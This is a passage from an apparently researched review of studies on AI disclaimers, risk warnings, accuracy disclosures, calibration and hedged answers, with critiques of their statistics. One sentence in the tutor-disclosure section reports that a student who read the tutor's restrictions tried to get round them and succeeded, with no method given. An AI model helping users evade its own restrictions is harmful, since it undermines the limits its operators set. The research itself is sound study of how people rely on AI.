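The students also relied very little on the advice, so a warning could not reduce their reliance much. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it fully, they averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. They had clinical training and had just committed to an answer, whereas a patient at home usually has no training and may have no answer in mind. A warning might affect the patient more, or the patient might not notice it.

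Each case deliberately included signs of both diagnoses, so students weren't wrong to switch or to keep their original diagnosis, and the trial can't show whether the warning led to better decisions. The warning may have made some students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

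### Logic questions and jars of beans

Bo, Wan and Anderson could tell good reliance from bad because their questions had correct answers. They gave 400 people in the United States two logic questions each from the LSAT, the law school entrance test, and asked them to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar and how many jellybeans were in another. Participants first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was wrong.

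One group received plain advice. A second received the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth received the reasoning without the answer, which people had to work out for themselves.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice or kept their own answer when the two disagreed. For the jars, moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as following it.

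| | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: rejected wrong advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: rejected unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 80% | 39% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 74% | 47% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 80% | 42% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only intervention that made people both more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means that people can't tell the difference. The ratio was 1.17 with plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer.

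This is the best result for a standing disclaimer in any of these experiments, but the evidence for it is not very strong. The p-value was 0.04, and this was one of 12 comparisons, because the researchers tested each of three interventions on the logic questions and at three thresholds for the jars. If no intervention had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up nearly 40% of the time. The comparisons overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how many logic questions they finally got right.

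Highlighting shows the trade-off that a warning usually involves. Taking the figures at face value, it led people to reject wrong advice 18 percentage points more often and to follow right advice 14 points less often. If both kinds of mistake matter equally and w is the share of disagreements in which the advice is wrong, highlighting helps only when

18 × w > 14 × (1 − w)

which means that w must be above about 44%. The experiment met that condition because the researchers had supplied so much wrong advice. A good chatbot would probably not meet it, and the same highlighting would then do more harm than good.

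None of the interventions improved appropriate reliance on the jar task. Leaving out the answer made people ignore helpful advice more often, perhaps because they didn't think the arithmetic was worth doing. The disclaimer made people adjust their answers less towards the advice on average, whether the advice was good or bad.

People's confidence was poorly matched to their decisions. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. The disclaimer helped a little here too. Among people who followed the advice, only those who had seen the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But the session took about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a fixed disclaimer may not last.

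### A tutor that made mistakes

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, a classroom study by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, comes closer to ordinary use. They gave 199 computer science students at a Canadian university a tutor based on GPT-4 for an assignment worth bonus marks. For some students, the tutor's replies ended with a reminder to check them. The model wrote the reminder afresh each time, so the wording varied.

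The tutor performed poorly on the first question. After using it to revise their answers, students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in those answers rose by almost one point on a 7-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 for students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 for the others. The paper concludes that disclaimers improved performance, but the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.06). Because the tutor's help mostly made answers worse, the study provides little evidence on whether the reminders would put students off good advice.

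Students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22. Some reminders mentioned that the tutor might not know enough about the student's context, which may have prompted students to supply more of it. If so, getting students to add context could be more useful than making them suspicious. For example, someone who reads that a chatbot doesn't know what other medicines he takes might tell it that he takes warfarin.

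### Warnings and credibility

A warning might also work by making the text itself seem less credible. Henestrosa and Kimmerle tested this in three experiments, published as *Always Check Important Information!* People read a statement describing AI's strengths, its limitations, or just the basics of the technology, then rated an article they believed an AI had written, alone or with a human.

In the first experiment, with 341 people, whether participants had read about strengths or limitations made no clear difference to how credible they found the article. A neutral style raised its credibility by almost one point on a 7-point scale compared with an opinionated style. Readers seem to judge a text much more by how it is written than by what they have just learned about its author.

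The second experiment, with 409 people, gave some evidence that warnings work. For an article by an AI alone, readers found the author less credible after a statement about limitations than after the basic statement. The effect disappeared when readers believed a human had checked and revised the text.

The third experiment, with 512 German-speaking adults, suggested the opposite. The basic statement had no effect, and people who read about the limitations of AI rated the author as slightly more credible. For an article by an AI alone, the average was 5.66 out of 7 after the limitations statement and 5.25 with no statement. Henestrosa suggests that any information about a technology, even about its weaknesses, may make it seem more trustworthy to people who know little about it. Similarly, in an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), which the paper cites, people who learned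 why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it and relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have.

The analysis of the third experiment excluded everyone who had failed the memory test, so it covered only people who had read the disclaimer and remembered it. The disclaimer therefore had a better chance of working than it would have in a chat window. However, all three experiments measured credibility, and people may hesitate to act on an article even if they find it credible.

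### Two audits of medical answers

Chatbots can also put a warning in the answer itself, such as opening a reply to a health question with "I'm not a doctor". Two audits seem to disagree about how often this happens. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, each asked three times. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

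The 2022 figure is less reliable than the trend because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety and interactions of medicines. Even before the decline, a question about warfarin and ibuprofen would hardly ever have produced a disclaimer. Rates also differed widely between models from the same year, such as 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

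Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for answers about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit their other results. One of the four models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about 26% of those about mammograms and skin. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis et al., 2026) tested four models on 227 real patients' questions in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% recommended seeing a medical professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral. The advice was more forceful in more urgent cases.

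Much of the disagreement comes from what each audit counted. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model is not a medical professional or can't replace one, and deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues combined disclaimers and referrals in one five-point scale and recorded only the highest category in each answer.

| Sentence in the answer | Sharma and colleagues | Reis and colleagues |
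|---|---|---|
| "I am not a doctor" | Disclaimer | 2, general disclaimer |
| "See a doctor if it gets worse" | No disclaimer | 3, conditional referral |
| "Make an appointment with your doctor" | No disclaimer | 4, explicit referral |
| "Go to the emergency department now" | No disclaimer | 5, urgent referral |

Both audits included Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers to medical questions, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers contained an explicit or urgent referral. The findings are compatible because an answer that sends the patient to a doctor without mentioning the model's limits counts as having no disclaimer in the first audit but scores at least 4 out of 5 in the second.

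The questions also differed. Reis and colleagues used only patients' descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms, for which a referral is a natural reply, whereas the other audit also included questions about medicines and test results. Neither audit can show whether newer models have replaced "I am not a doctor" with "see your doctor", because one didn't count referrals and the other tested models at a single point in time. Both accessed the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so their counts exclude the disclaimer at the bottom of the chat window.

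Warnings were more common for more urgent questions, but that doesn't mean they were well aimed. Two raters had classed 40 of the 227 questions as highly urgent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87 urgent referrals, so at least 47 went to people with less urgent problems. GPT-4o gave only 23, two of them for low-urgency cases, so at least 19 of the 40 most urgent cases got no urgent referral. Some of those patients may have needed only a prompt appointment. GPT-4o also did the scoring, with moderate to substantial agreement with doctors. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have given urgent referrals too often and GPT-4o not often enough.

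### The case for fewer disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline in medical disclaimers dangerous and want one in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. But losing routine disclaimers like "I am not a doctor" may not matter much, and could even help. Most users already know that a chatbot isn't a doctor. Specific advice like "ask a pharmacist before you take both" is more useful because it tells them what to do.

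Rarer warnings can also be more informative. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. If every answer has a warning, 1% of the warnings are on wrong answers. If the chatbot instead warns about 80 of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, it gives 1,070 warnings, and about 7.5% of them are on wrong answers. Someone who checks every answer with a warning then has roughly a ninth as many to check. Bo and colleagues mention a similar approach, showing disclaimers only where error rates are particularly high.

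However, 20 wrong answers now carry no warning, and users may assume that an answer without one is safe. The approach also depends on the system being able to predict, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong. If warnings appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, they would be fewer but no more informative.

Reis and colleagues also point out that cautious advice could send people to doctors unnecessarily, and three of their four models gave most low-urgency patients an explicit referral. Disclaimers can affect behaviour in some settings. Reis and colleagues cite an experiment by Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) in which people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were more likely to contact a health professional. A review by Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it considered, though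 such warnings are among the easiest for an organisation to add.

### Labels, model cards and certificates

Labelling text as AI-written can change readers' attitudes without changing their conclusions. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that people were more critical of medical advice labelled as AI-generated than of identical advice attributed to a human expert. But the Royal Society's press release *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A simple disclaimer made no difference. A longer warning about the unreliability of AI lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's content did work, but this requires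 knowing what is wrong with it.

Other disclosures reach people before they use a system. A model card is a developer's description of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 is a long example. A trust label reduces such information to a mark or a grade, and a certificate adds an outside body's assurance that the product meets a standard. None of these can be tailored to the question a user is about to ask.

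The classroom study also tested disclosure before students used the tutor. Some read the full instructions the developers had given the model, others read a summary of its goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text. The researchers kept everyone on the page for at least 20 seconds. Neither disclosure protected students from the tutor's mistakes, although those who read the full instructions gained less confidence in their answers than those who read the unrelated text.

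Both disclosures raised expectations. Students who read about the tutor raised their ratings of its helpfulness by 0.36 points on a 7-point scale before trying it, while the other students' ratings hardly changed. After using it, they lowered their ratings by 1.28 points, compared with 0.83 for the others. Some seem to have taken a true account of what the tutor was meant to do as a description of how well it would do it. A model card that gives more space to a product's purpose than to its failures could easily have the same effect. Describing the restrictions also led at least one student to try to get round them, and that student succeeded.

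When Bo, Kumar and colleagues asked what else the students would have liked to know, many described something close to a model card, with accuracy figures, details of the training material and reports of mistakes that other students had found. Some also said that knowing who had built the tutor would make them trust it more. That is a reasonable thing to want to know, but the extra trust would help them only if the tutor deserved it.

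The students treated their professor's approval rather like a certificate. One would not have trusted the tutor without the professor's guarantee, and another thought it only passable but would use it mainly because the instructor had approved it. Some wanted the tutor or the teaching staff to be responsible for its mistakes. These comments come from one course, so they show how an endorsement can replace checking but not how often it does. Blanchard and colleagues raise the same concern about marketing. A company that promotes its chatbot as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat the answers as checked, which undermines its own disclaimer.

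Even an accurate certificate can therefore lead users to accept more false answers. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers 2% of the time, and users check half of its answers and catch 90% of the errors in those they check. They miss 55% of the wrong answers, which is 1.1% of all answers. The company then reduces the error rate to 1.5% and earns a certificate. If users respond by checking only one answer in ten, they miss 91% of the wrong answers, which is about 1.4% of all answers, up from 1.1%.

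## Explaining particular risks to users

A company could replace "AI can make mistakes" with a message about which mistakes to expect, when they are likely and what to do about them. Research on health and safety warnings offers two ideas for writing one.

### Two ideas from risk communication

The mental models approach starts from what people already believe about how a hazard arises. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, a message is useful when it fits how the reader already understands the hazard and is relevant to a decision they face.

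Many people in the survey Mishra described pictured an AI tool as a database. They may take "AI can make mistakes" to mean that a few entries are wrong, which gives them no reason to be more careful with an unusual question. It would help them more to learn that a chatbot can write an answer even when it has very little to base it on. A user who already knows this might need to hear something else, such as how much the answer depends on the symptoms they leave out.

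In the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, people facing a threat judge how serious it is and whether they can do anything about it. If it seems serious and they see nothing they can do, they may avoid the subject to ease their worry, without reducing the danger. A warning that chatbots make mistakes about medicines could have this effect on someone with a sore back who doesn't know who else to ask.

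Warnings without advice may still be useful. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which messages that appealed to fear generally worked, and worked better when they also told people how to respond.

### An experiment with risk cards

Zhou and colleagues compared the usual disclaimer with more detailed explanations in an experiment whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. They recruited 540 US adults online and excluded 40 who failed an attention check.

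Of the remaining 500 people, 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card had the name of a risk, a brief explanation, an example conversation about health and a note on what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, a user asked how to prepare for starting a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumed the partner was a husband.

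The cards came in four versions, two using Weidinger and colleagues' general taxonomy and two using a taxonomy of risks in public health. One version of each kind began with extra cards about how LLMs work, for example that they generate text from probabilities and that their claims are hard to trace to a source. Before moving on from each card, participants had to wait five seconds, then rate its importance and say whether they had known about the risk.

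Everyone then clicked through the same five conversations, about prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and eating habits. ChatGPT had written the replies in January 2026. Finally, participants answered 11 questions about trusting LLMs with their health, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Average trust was 3.13 in the disclaimer group and 2.73 among people who had read any of the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the cards would be less trusting about 62% of the time.

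Health-specific cards lowered trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than general ones (d = −0.26, p = 0.021). Explaining how LLMs work had no clear effect (d = −0.21, p = 0.071). These estimates are so close that the experiment gives little reason to think a relevant context matters more than an explanation of how LLMs work. The health-specific cards also came from a different taxonomy, so they differed from the general ones in more than their relevance.

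People's average confidence in deciding when to use an LLM for health questions was slightly lower with the cards (3.85) than without them (3.97), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the cards would increase confidence.

They also asked how comfortable people would be using an LLM and a traditional search engine for five kinds of task. The table shows how the cards changed people's preference for the LLM over search.

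| Task | Change, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Practical help with a condition such as arthritis | −0.30 | 0.008 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | 0.006 |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | 0.055 |
| Healthy habits | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Companionship | −0.07 | 0.60 |

With five tests, a cautious reader might require a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05, and the first two results would still meet that threshold. Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred the LLM. That is weak evidence that people trust chatbots too much as companions, since the alternative, a list of web pages, offers little companionship.

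### Who lost trust and who lost confidence

The cards had the largest effect on people who knew least about AI. Zhou and colleagues measured AI literacy with two questions and estimated how the effect of the cards changed with each correct answer. A rough calculation from their estimates and the group averages gives a loss of about 0.7 points of trust and 0.6 points of confidence for someone who got both questions wrong. Someone who got both right would lose only about 0.1 points of trust and would gain about 0.3 points of confidence. People who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems also lost more confidence than those who do.

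The paper's methods section gives 15 tests of whether personal traits changed the effect of the cards, but the results section gives 10, and it is unclear which is right. Three tests were significant at the usual 0.05 level. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests gives a stricter threshold of 0.003 for 15 tests or 0.005 for 10. Only the link between literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) meets either threshold, so the results for literacy and trust (p = 0.033) and for enjoyment of thinking (p = 0.019) are tentative.

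In the disclaimer group, people with the lowest literacy scores trusted LLMs most and were the most confident about when to use them. The link between low scores and trust may be partly due to how the test was written. One of its two questions asked how to treat information from an LLM, and two of the wrong answers were that it is always, or generally, more trustworthy than information found on the internet. People who trust LLMs a great deal are likely to choose one of those answers and so get a low score.

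### Is less trust an improvement?

Zhou and colleagues call the cards a "corrective" for misplaced trust. That is right only if trust was too high to begin with, which the experiment can't show. The disclaimer group's trust score was 3.13, barely above the middle of the scale.

Less agreement seems wise for some of the 11 statements, such as that people could always rely on LLMs in a tough health situation, or that they would not hesitate to use the information. But people who had read the cards also rated LLMs lower on beliefs such as being effective at providing health information, even though they had just read sensible replies. The reply about prediabetes, for example, explained the term correctly and told the user to discuss the result with their doctor. If LLMs are good at such explanations, some of the trust people lost was deserved.

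Participants in the experiment didn't have to make any decisions, so it provides no evidence on whether the cards would stop people from acting on false answers or discourage them from acting on true ones. Every group also saw some kind of warning, so we can't tell whether the disclaimer had any effect.

The comparison between cards and disclaimer also mixes the effect of what the cards said with the effect of how much attention people paid to them. The other participants had to stop at each card, rate it and write down their thoughts, while the disclaimer group skipped this part of the study. A chatbot user with a sore back would probably close such a card within a second. The effect may also fade, which the study could not detect because the researchers measured trust only once, shortly after people read the cards.

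The flat result for confidence is hard to interpret because a drop in confidence among the most confident people may be an improvement if they were the ones who knew least. Zhou and colleagues point out that they measured how sure people felt, not whether people would decide well.

The researchers also connect the result to the idea that warning people about a threat without telling them how to respond leads to avoidance. This idea fits the experiment, since the cards described what could go wrong and gave no advice. But no group received cards with advice, and the researchers didn't measure avoidance, so the experiment didn't test the idea.

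### What people made of the cards

Participants wrote a short comment after each set of cards. The 570 comments suggest that many people learned something from the examples. One participant knew that LLMs can be inaccurate but "did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts". Another had thought some of the example replies were fine until the card explained the problem.

Some people misunderstood the examples. A privacy example led one participant to believe that an AI was "able to pull a real person's medical records". Another saw a chatbot refer to a user's age and concluded that it was secretly collecting data. Because vivid examples are easy to remember, a misread one may leave someone worse informed than a vague warning would. A company could catch such mistakes before release by asking a few dozen people to explain each card in their own words.

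Others didn't believe the examples. One wrote that this AI gave much worse answers than any they had used, and another suspected that their $20-a-month subscription explained the difference. They may have been right, because models have improved a lot and the examples were taken or adapted from published taxonomies. A warning based on an old failure can lose credibility when the reader tries the same question and gets a good answer.

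Many people concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but rarely wrote what they would verify or how. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a larger survey of 1,503 people in the United States, conducted in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked results at least some of the time, but only 25% mentioned comparing them with another source. About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, an approach that would miss a well-worded error on an unfamiliar subject.

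Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample messages. "Verify the results" got about four helpful marks for each unhelpful one, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". When asked what else they wanted to know, some people requested information that standing disclaimers don't include: how to check the results, how often the AI is wrong and which topics it is more reliable on.

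But people's preferences are a poor guide to what protects them. Participants also liked phrases about AI "constantly improving", and the paper recommends telling users that models are getting better. Three of its five authors work at Google, which has an interest in that message. The message may well be true, but it doesn't help users judge the answer in front of them.

### Describing where a system fails

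The idea of telling people which topics are less reliable predates chatbots. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people classify hotel reviews as real or fake, label satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone. A second saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI with 90% accuracy, but that the researchers had scripted. Of each person's 30 items, 20 were of ordinary kinds, on which the "AI" was right 95% of the time. The other ten were of two kinds on which it was right only 40% or 20% of the time. A third group saw the suggestions and also a note with the accuracy for each of those ten.

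In two of the three tasks, people who had both the suggestions and the notes did better than people working alone. Overall, they did not do significantly better than people who had only the suggestions. The notes clearly helped people correct errors in only one of the six difficult groups, which consisted of two kinds of woodpecker. Blanchard and colleagues write in a review that the notes improved error detection and appropriate reliance across all three tasks, but these results do not support such a broad claim. The notes made no difference to how much people said they trusted the AI, so a message can change what people do without changing the trust they report.

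The hotel reviews show why a failure rate isn't enough. Each review was either real or fake, so when a note gave the AI's accuracy as 20%, choosing the opposite of its suggestion would have been right four times out of five. But people who saw the note didn't do significantly better on those reviews than people who didn't. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know what to do with the information. Telling them to choose the opposite answer would have been simpler and more useful.

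An LLM can fail in far more ways than a bird classifier. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5. Before and after the lesson, participants judged whether they should use the model for each of the same 20 exam questions. Eighteen participants made better judgements after the lesson.

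Participants got worse in four subjects, though. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied a description to questions it didn't fit. The study had no comparison group, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. In an earlier study, similar teaching did not help people answer more questions correctly with an LLM. Both results can be true, because someone who knows that the model is unreliable on a question may still need another source to find the answer.

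Failure descriptions may also become less useful as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for kinds of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the newer GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. If that pattern holds more widely, the errors that remain are scattered, so there is less to teach users. Old lessons can also do harm, because someone who learned not to use GPT-3.5 for elementary mathematics would miss out on useful help if they followed the same advice with newer models.

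### Discrediting the source

A company could also try to make users more sceptical of everything an AI writes. The long warning that Emily Spearing and colleagues tested in the Royal Society experiments did this, but the misleading article still swayed readers. The article argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the second experiment, the article contained invented experts and statistics. The warning mentioned that AI can invent both, but readers may not have known enough economics to spot them.

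In the second experiment, the warning reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations (p = 0.071), and correcting the article afterwards reduced it by 0.36 (p = 0.008). Only the correction's effect was significant, but the difference between the two effects could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The warning and correction together reduced the article's influence to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. General scepticism may therefore be useful when people also learn what is wrong with a particular claim.

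A follow-up study suggests that even warning people about a specific falsehood does not remove all of its influence. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 2,500 people in the UK read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake, an AI-generated video, in which a witness accused a politician of being the driver. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake and that its content was probably false. These viewers thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who had never seen the video did.

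In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting the witness reduced the video's influence but didn't make the warning more effective. With both the warning and the discrediting, about half the influence remained. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept using the accusation because they had no other explanation of who had been driving. A video accusation is quite different from a chatbot's answer about medicines, but someone who learns that the chatbot's answer is unreliable, and has no other answer, may also go on using it.

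### Giving users a number

Some people in Kelley's survey wanted to know how often AI is wrong. The usual advice from health communication would be for companies to tell them in natural frequencies, such as "5 in 100 answers", and to give absolute instead of relative risks. "Half as many errors" could mean a fall from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100, or from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and users would need to do much more checking in the first case.

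Zhou and colleagues doubt that this works for general-purpose chatbots. They think nobody can reliably estimate how often a prompt leads to harm, because people can ask anything and answers to the same question vary. That is a little too strong, since testers can measure an error rate on a defined set of questions. But users don't know whether their own question resembles those in the set.

Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 1 in 100 answers about common medicine combinations and 20 in 100 about rare ones, and that 95% of the questions are about common ones. The overall rate is then

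0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 in 100

The company could truthfully tell users that about 2 in 100 answers are wrong. But that is about twice the error rate for common combinations and a tenth of the rate for rare ones. People asking about rare combinations most need the warning, and the number would reassure them. The overall rate would also change with every new model and whenever people began to ask about different medicines.

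A high accuracy figure can also encourage users to rely on a system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy could lead people to rely on it more. This reliance is fine if the figure applies to the user's question.

Error rates are more useful for a chatbot with one narrow task. If a hospital has a chatbot that only answers questions about preparing for a colonoscopy, its staff could check 1,000 real answers and report, for example, that 5 were wrong. A patient could reasonably apply that figure to their own question. When someone asks a general chatbot about their own medicines, no published rate matches their question as well, so the chatbot would do better to describe when errors are more likely.

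### A message about medicines

Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy includes harm from false or misleading information, such as a wrong dose of medicine. Zhou and colleagues kept the wording of their source taxonomies to avoid biasing the experiment, but acknowledge that people without technical training may find some of it hard to follow. The following is an untested illustration of how to explain the risk of false information to a user who has just asked whether two medicines are safe together.

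> Chatbots sometimes get medicine combinations wrong. This is more likely if one of the medicines is uncommon, or if you haven't mentioned everything you take. A wrong answer can sound just as certain as a correct one. It's best to ask a pharmacist before you add or stop a medicine, and to tell them everything you take.

The message begins by naming one specific error that could occur. The second sentence gives the conditions that raise the risk. For the man with the sore back, one is that he hasn't mentioned his warfarin, which he can fix immediately by adding it to his question. Only the third sentence explains why people miss such errors, and it corrects the belief that a confident answer must have come from a record. If the message had to be shorter, this sentence would be the one to cut, because explaining the mechanism had no clear effect in Zhou's experiment.

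The last sentence gives the reader something to do. It covers stopping a medicine as well as adding one, because a false alarm can hurt someone who stops taking tablets they need. It also doesn't tell people to distrust the chatbot, since the chatbot may well be right.

Cabrera and colleagues suggest that descriptions of a system's failures should be actionable, simple and limited to common or serious errors. The message meets these standards reasonably well for questions about medicines, but it would be useless below a recipe. The chatbot would therefore have to recognise a medicine question before showing the message, and would need different messages for questions about legal deadlines or chest pain. If it showed this message every time somebody mentioned a painkiller, regular users would soon stop reading it.

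The advice also depends on the reader being able to reach a pharmacist. On a Sunday evening when every pharmacy is closed, the reader learns of a threat but can't follow the advice. A local version could add the number of a telephone health service open at night.

Cleaveland and Newman urged companies in 2023 to keep measuring whether their risk messages work. To test this one, a company or an independent researcher could give people a mix of right and wrong answers about medicines, along with the message, the usual disclaimer or neither. The tester would then record what people decide to take and whether they contact a pharmacist. Including right answers would help show whether the message had only made people more suspicious.

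## Uncertainty and sources shown in the answer

A chatbot can attach a signal to a single answer, such as "I'm not sure, but these two medicines seem to be safe together", or a link to a leaflet. Unlike a standing disclaimer, this signal can help users distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones, but only if it tracks accuracy. If a chatbot writes "I'm not sure" as often before right answers as before wrong ones, the phrase is no more informative than a standing disclaimer.

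### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove correct. Suppose a chatbot marks 100 answers "90% sure" and 70 of them are right. Its stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high, so it is overconfident. Suppose it also marks 300 answers "60% sure" and 180 of those are right, which leaves no gap. Researchers usually combine such groups into one figure, the expected calibration error, by weighting each gap by the number of answers in the group:

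(100/400) × 20 + (300/400) × 0 = 5 percentage points

The figure counts too little confidence and too much confidence as equally bad.

A well-calibrated confidence signal may still not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time could mark every answer "80% sure" and have a calibration error of zero. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence levels would score 50% and a perfect signal 100%.

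### What the model computes and what the reader believes

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model computes for its answer, the certainty its wording expresses, or how certain the reader takes the answer to be. A model might compute a 60% chance that its answer about two medicines is right, write "Yes, you can take these together", and leave the reader 95% sure.

The probability a model gives the next token is not the probability that a statement is true, because the model may divide its probability between several wordings of the same fact. Researchers work around this by restricting the answer to a letter from A to D, by asking the model whether its answer is true and reading off the probability of "true", or by asking the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree.

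*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities models gave their answers with what people believed. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Given a right and a wrong answer, the models gave the right one a higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time, while people rated it as more likely to be right only about 60% of the time. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that didn't reach the reader.

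In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People's confidence followed the wording, but it also rose with length. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, this ability, called discrimination, was 54% with long explanations and 57% when people saw only the answer and a statement of certainty. Someone who asks a chatbot for more detail may therefore become more confident in the answer without getting better at judging whether it is right.

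Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, and nobody used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

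### "I'm not sure, but…"

In the best-known test of hedging, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most of them saw answers from an invented AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Participants could open the links in the answers or search the web themselves.

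The table shows how often people gave the correct answer.

| | All questions | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI system | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about nine points. The four-point gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis that separated right answers from wrong ones suggests that the improvement came from less overreliance.

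The researchers had placed the hedges at random, no more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so the hedges couldn't have shown people which answers to doubt. More likely, people did better because the hedges made them warier in general, which helped when the system was wrong half the time. The hedges also prompted some checking. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

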